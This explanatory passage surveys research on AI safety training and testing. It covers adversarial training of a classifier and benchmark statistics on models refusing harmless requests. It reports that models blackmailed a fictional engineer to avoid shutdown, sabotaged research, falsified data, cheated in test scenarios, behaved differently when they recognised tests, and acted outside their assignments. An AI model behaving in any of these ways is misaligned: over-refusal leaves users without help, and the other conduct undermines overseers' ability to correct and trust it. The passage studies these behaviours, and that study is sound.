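The complete cycle of attack, retraining and retesting predates today's agents. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a deliberately simple failure. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A second network, the classifier, had to block any proposed sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The researchers counted each such sentence it let through as a catastrophe.

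The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that it accepted. Then the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
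|---|---|---|
| Average time to fool the classifier, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to fool it, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious sentences missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences blocked in ordinary stories | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Preference for filtered over unfiltered text (50% means equal) | 49.3% | 49.4% |

The training made attacks take about twice as long and did not harm ordinary output. There was little room for improvement on ordinary stories, because the original classifier had missed only two injuries in 100,033 test passages. After the training, a contractor using the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour.

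Passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so its remaining weaknesses seem to be mostly old ones. Repairing the simulated wrestler, by contrast, created a new weakness.

Both classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers barely noticed a loss of quality because the generator proposes another sentence whenever the classifier rejects one. Caution therefore did unusually little harm, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that much of their reliability depended on it. An assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would leave those users without help.

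### Refusing harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request because it sounds risky is like braking for a pedestrian who is sitting on a bench. Two common benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, consist of such requests, as *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured the effect of safety training on three small open models. After the training, two of them resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest resisted 75%. But the training also increased needless refusals, and the models ended up rejecting more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. The paper also tracked individual prompts while the smallest model trained, and found that its probability of refusing a normal one reached about 10% in the early and middle phases.

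The studies emphasise misleading cues as a cause of models refusing harmless requests, though wrong base rates could also contribute. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals. If a model is trained on "Write a step-by-step guide to stealing a car" followed by a refusal, it may associate refusal with step-by-step guides as well as with theft. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls such cues refusal triggers. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) adds that many training answers open with the same stock refusal, which the model can learn to attach to superficial wording.

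To reduce refusals of harmless requests, *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds harmless requests that look like attacks, for example because they begin with elaborate role-play. This is like adding pedestrians to a driving simulation who turn their heads but stay on the kerb. The model being trained answers each request four times. If at least one answer isn't a refusal, that answer becomes the training example. If all four are refusals, the program drops the request.

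The larger of the two models in that study refused 17.5% of the time, and the filter kept 91% of the requests. If refusals had been equally likely for every request, all four answers would have been refusals for only about 0.1% of requests (0.175⁴), not 9%, so the refusals must have been concentrated on particular requests. The filter discards these requests, though they are the ones where the model most needs a good example. A person or a less cautious model could write the missing answers.

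Comparisons between released models show the trade-off in both directions. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests of agents, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security work most often of the models compared and refused malicious requests least often. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures, so the two need not conflict, but its training differed from its predecessors' in too many ways to show what caused the improvement.

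### Training near the test or on broader material

Developers who find misconduct can train the model on similar scenarios or on broader data. Anthropic compared the two approaches after finding that its models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the longer technical report. Most of its experiments on training data used Claude Sonnet 4 and three dilemmas, in which the agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

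| Added training material | Size | Average misconduct in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the agent behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

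The second row shows surprisingly poor performance, since every training example showed the agent turning down a temptation much like those in the test. To produce the better examples used in the third row, the researchers instructed the model to think carefully about ethics or honesty when writing its answers, then removed those instructions before training. The new answers also discussed why the misconduct would be wrong.

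In the advice data, a user asks for help with a difficult decision, and the model has no tools and no incentive to misbehave. This data is much less similar to the test than the dilemma data is, yet 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The model trained on advice also generalised better, with the best overall result on a wider automated assessment of misconduct, ahead of the models trained on either the small or the large set of similar dilemmas.

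Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on dilemmas similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

Even that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the advice answers had also gone through a more careful writing process. In its last step, a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Without this step, training on advice reduced misconduct only to 19%, worse than the 15% from plain near-test examples. Broad material therefore achieved little by itself but worked when combined with carefully reasoned answers. Near-test dilemmas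 might also have generalised better if their answers had gone through the same process.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations produced a smaller improvement across the dilemmas, even though the model never needed the tools.

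Training on scenarios that resemble the test also makes the test a less reliable measure of how a model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide misconduct from developers without making it much rarer in other situations. They still consider it sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one known trick. Their experiments mainly covered Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, so it is uncertain whether broader training material also works better for the largest ones.

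### When the model recognises the test

Simulator-only cues can mislead a driving policy, and a language model may also work out that it is being tested and why. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to study training against hidden misconduct in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Anthropic cites that study, among others, when warning that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated.

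The simplest way to measure how often a model recognizes a test is to search its chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Before Astra's release, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that, because Astra recognized tests so often, low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

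Researchers can set aside the runs in which a model mentions being tested. When OpenAI did this in its simulation of employees' tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% in the full set. This method misses runs in which a model recognizes the test but doesn't say so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less than its predecessor, although other analyses suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

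Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal activity. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal activity connects the model's recognition of a test to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that one can't tell from these percentages whether recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

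peralice took a scenario in which Anthropic's models cheat and added a line at the start telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on a single scenario, but the method is sound, since it changes only what the model reads about the test and measures the effect on its behaviour.

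Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's test of respect for warnings and in roughly similar cases from real Codex use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

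The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more. Models respected the warning in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting it, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. A model that thought this may have mistaken a genuine warning for a malicious instruction and ignored it. Astra failed this same test 19% of the time and Sol 64%, so some of Astra's improvement could come from guessing the purpose correctly more often.

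More realistic simulations should make models less likely to recognize that they're being tested, but isolation limits realism because it requires simulated tools, which make mistakes that real ones don't. To measure realism, OpenAI showed a language model pairs of transcripts, one real and one with simulated tools, and asked it to pick the real one. For Astra, the judging model picked the simulated transcript 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models.

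In AISI's hacking tasks, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked only targets it had correctly judged to be simulated, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. AISI is running further experiments to test this. But it notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their assignment.
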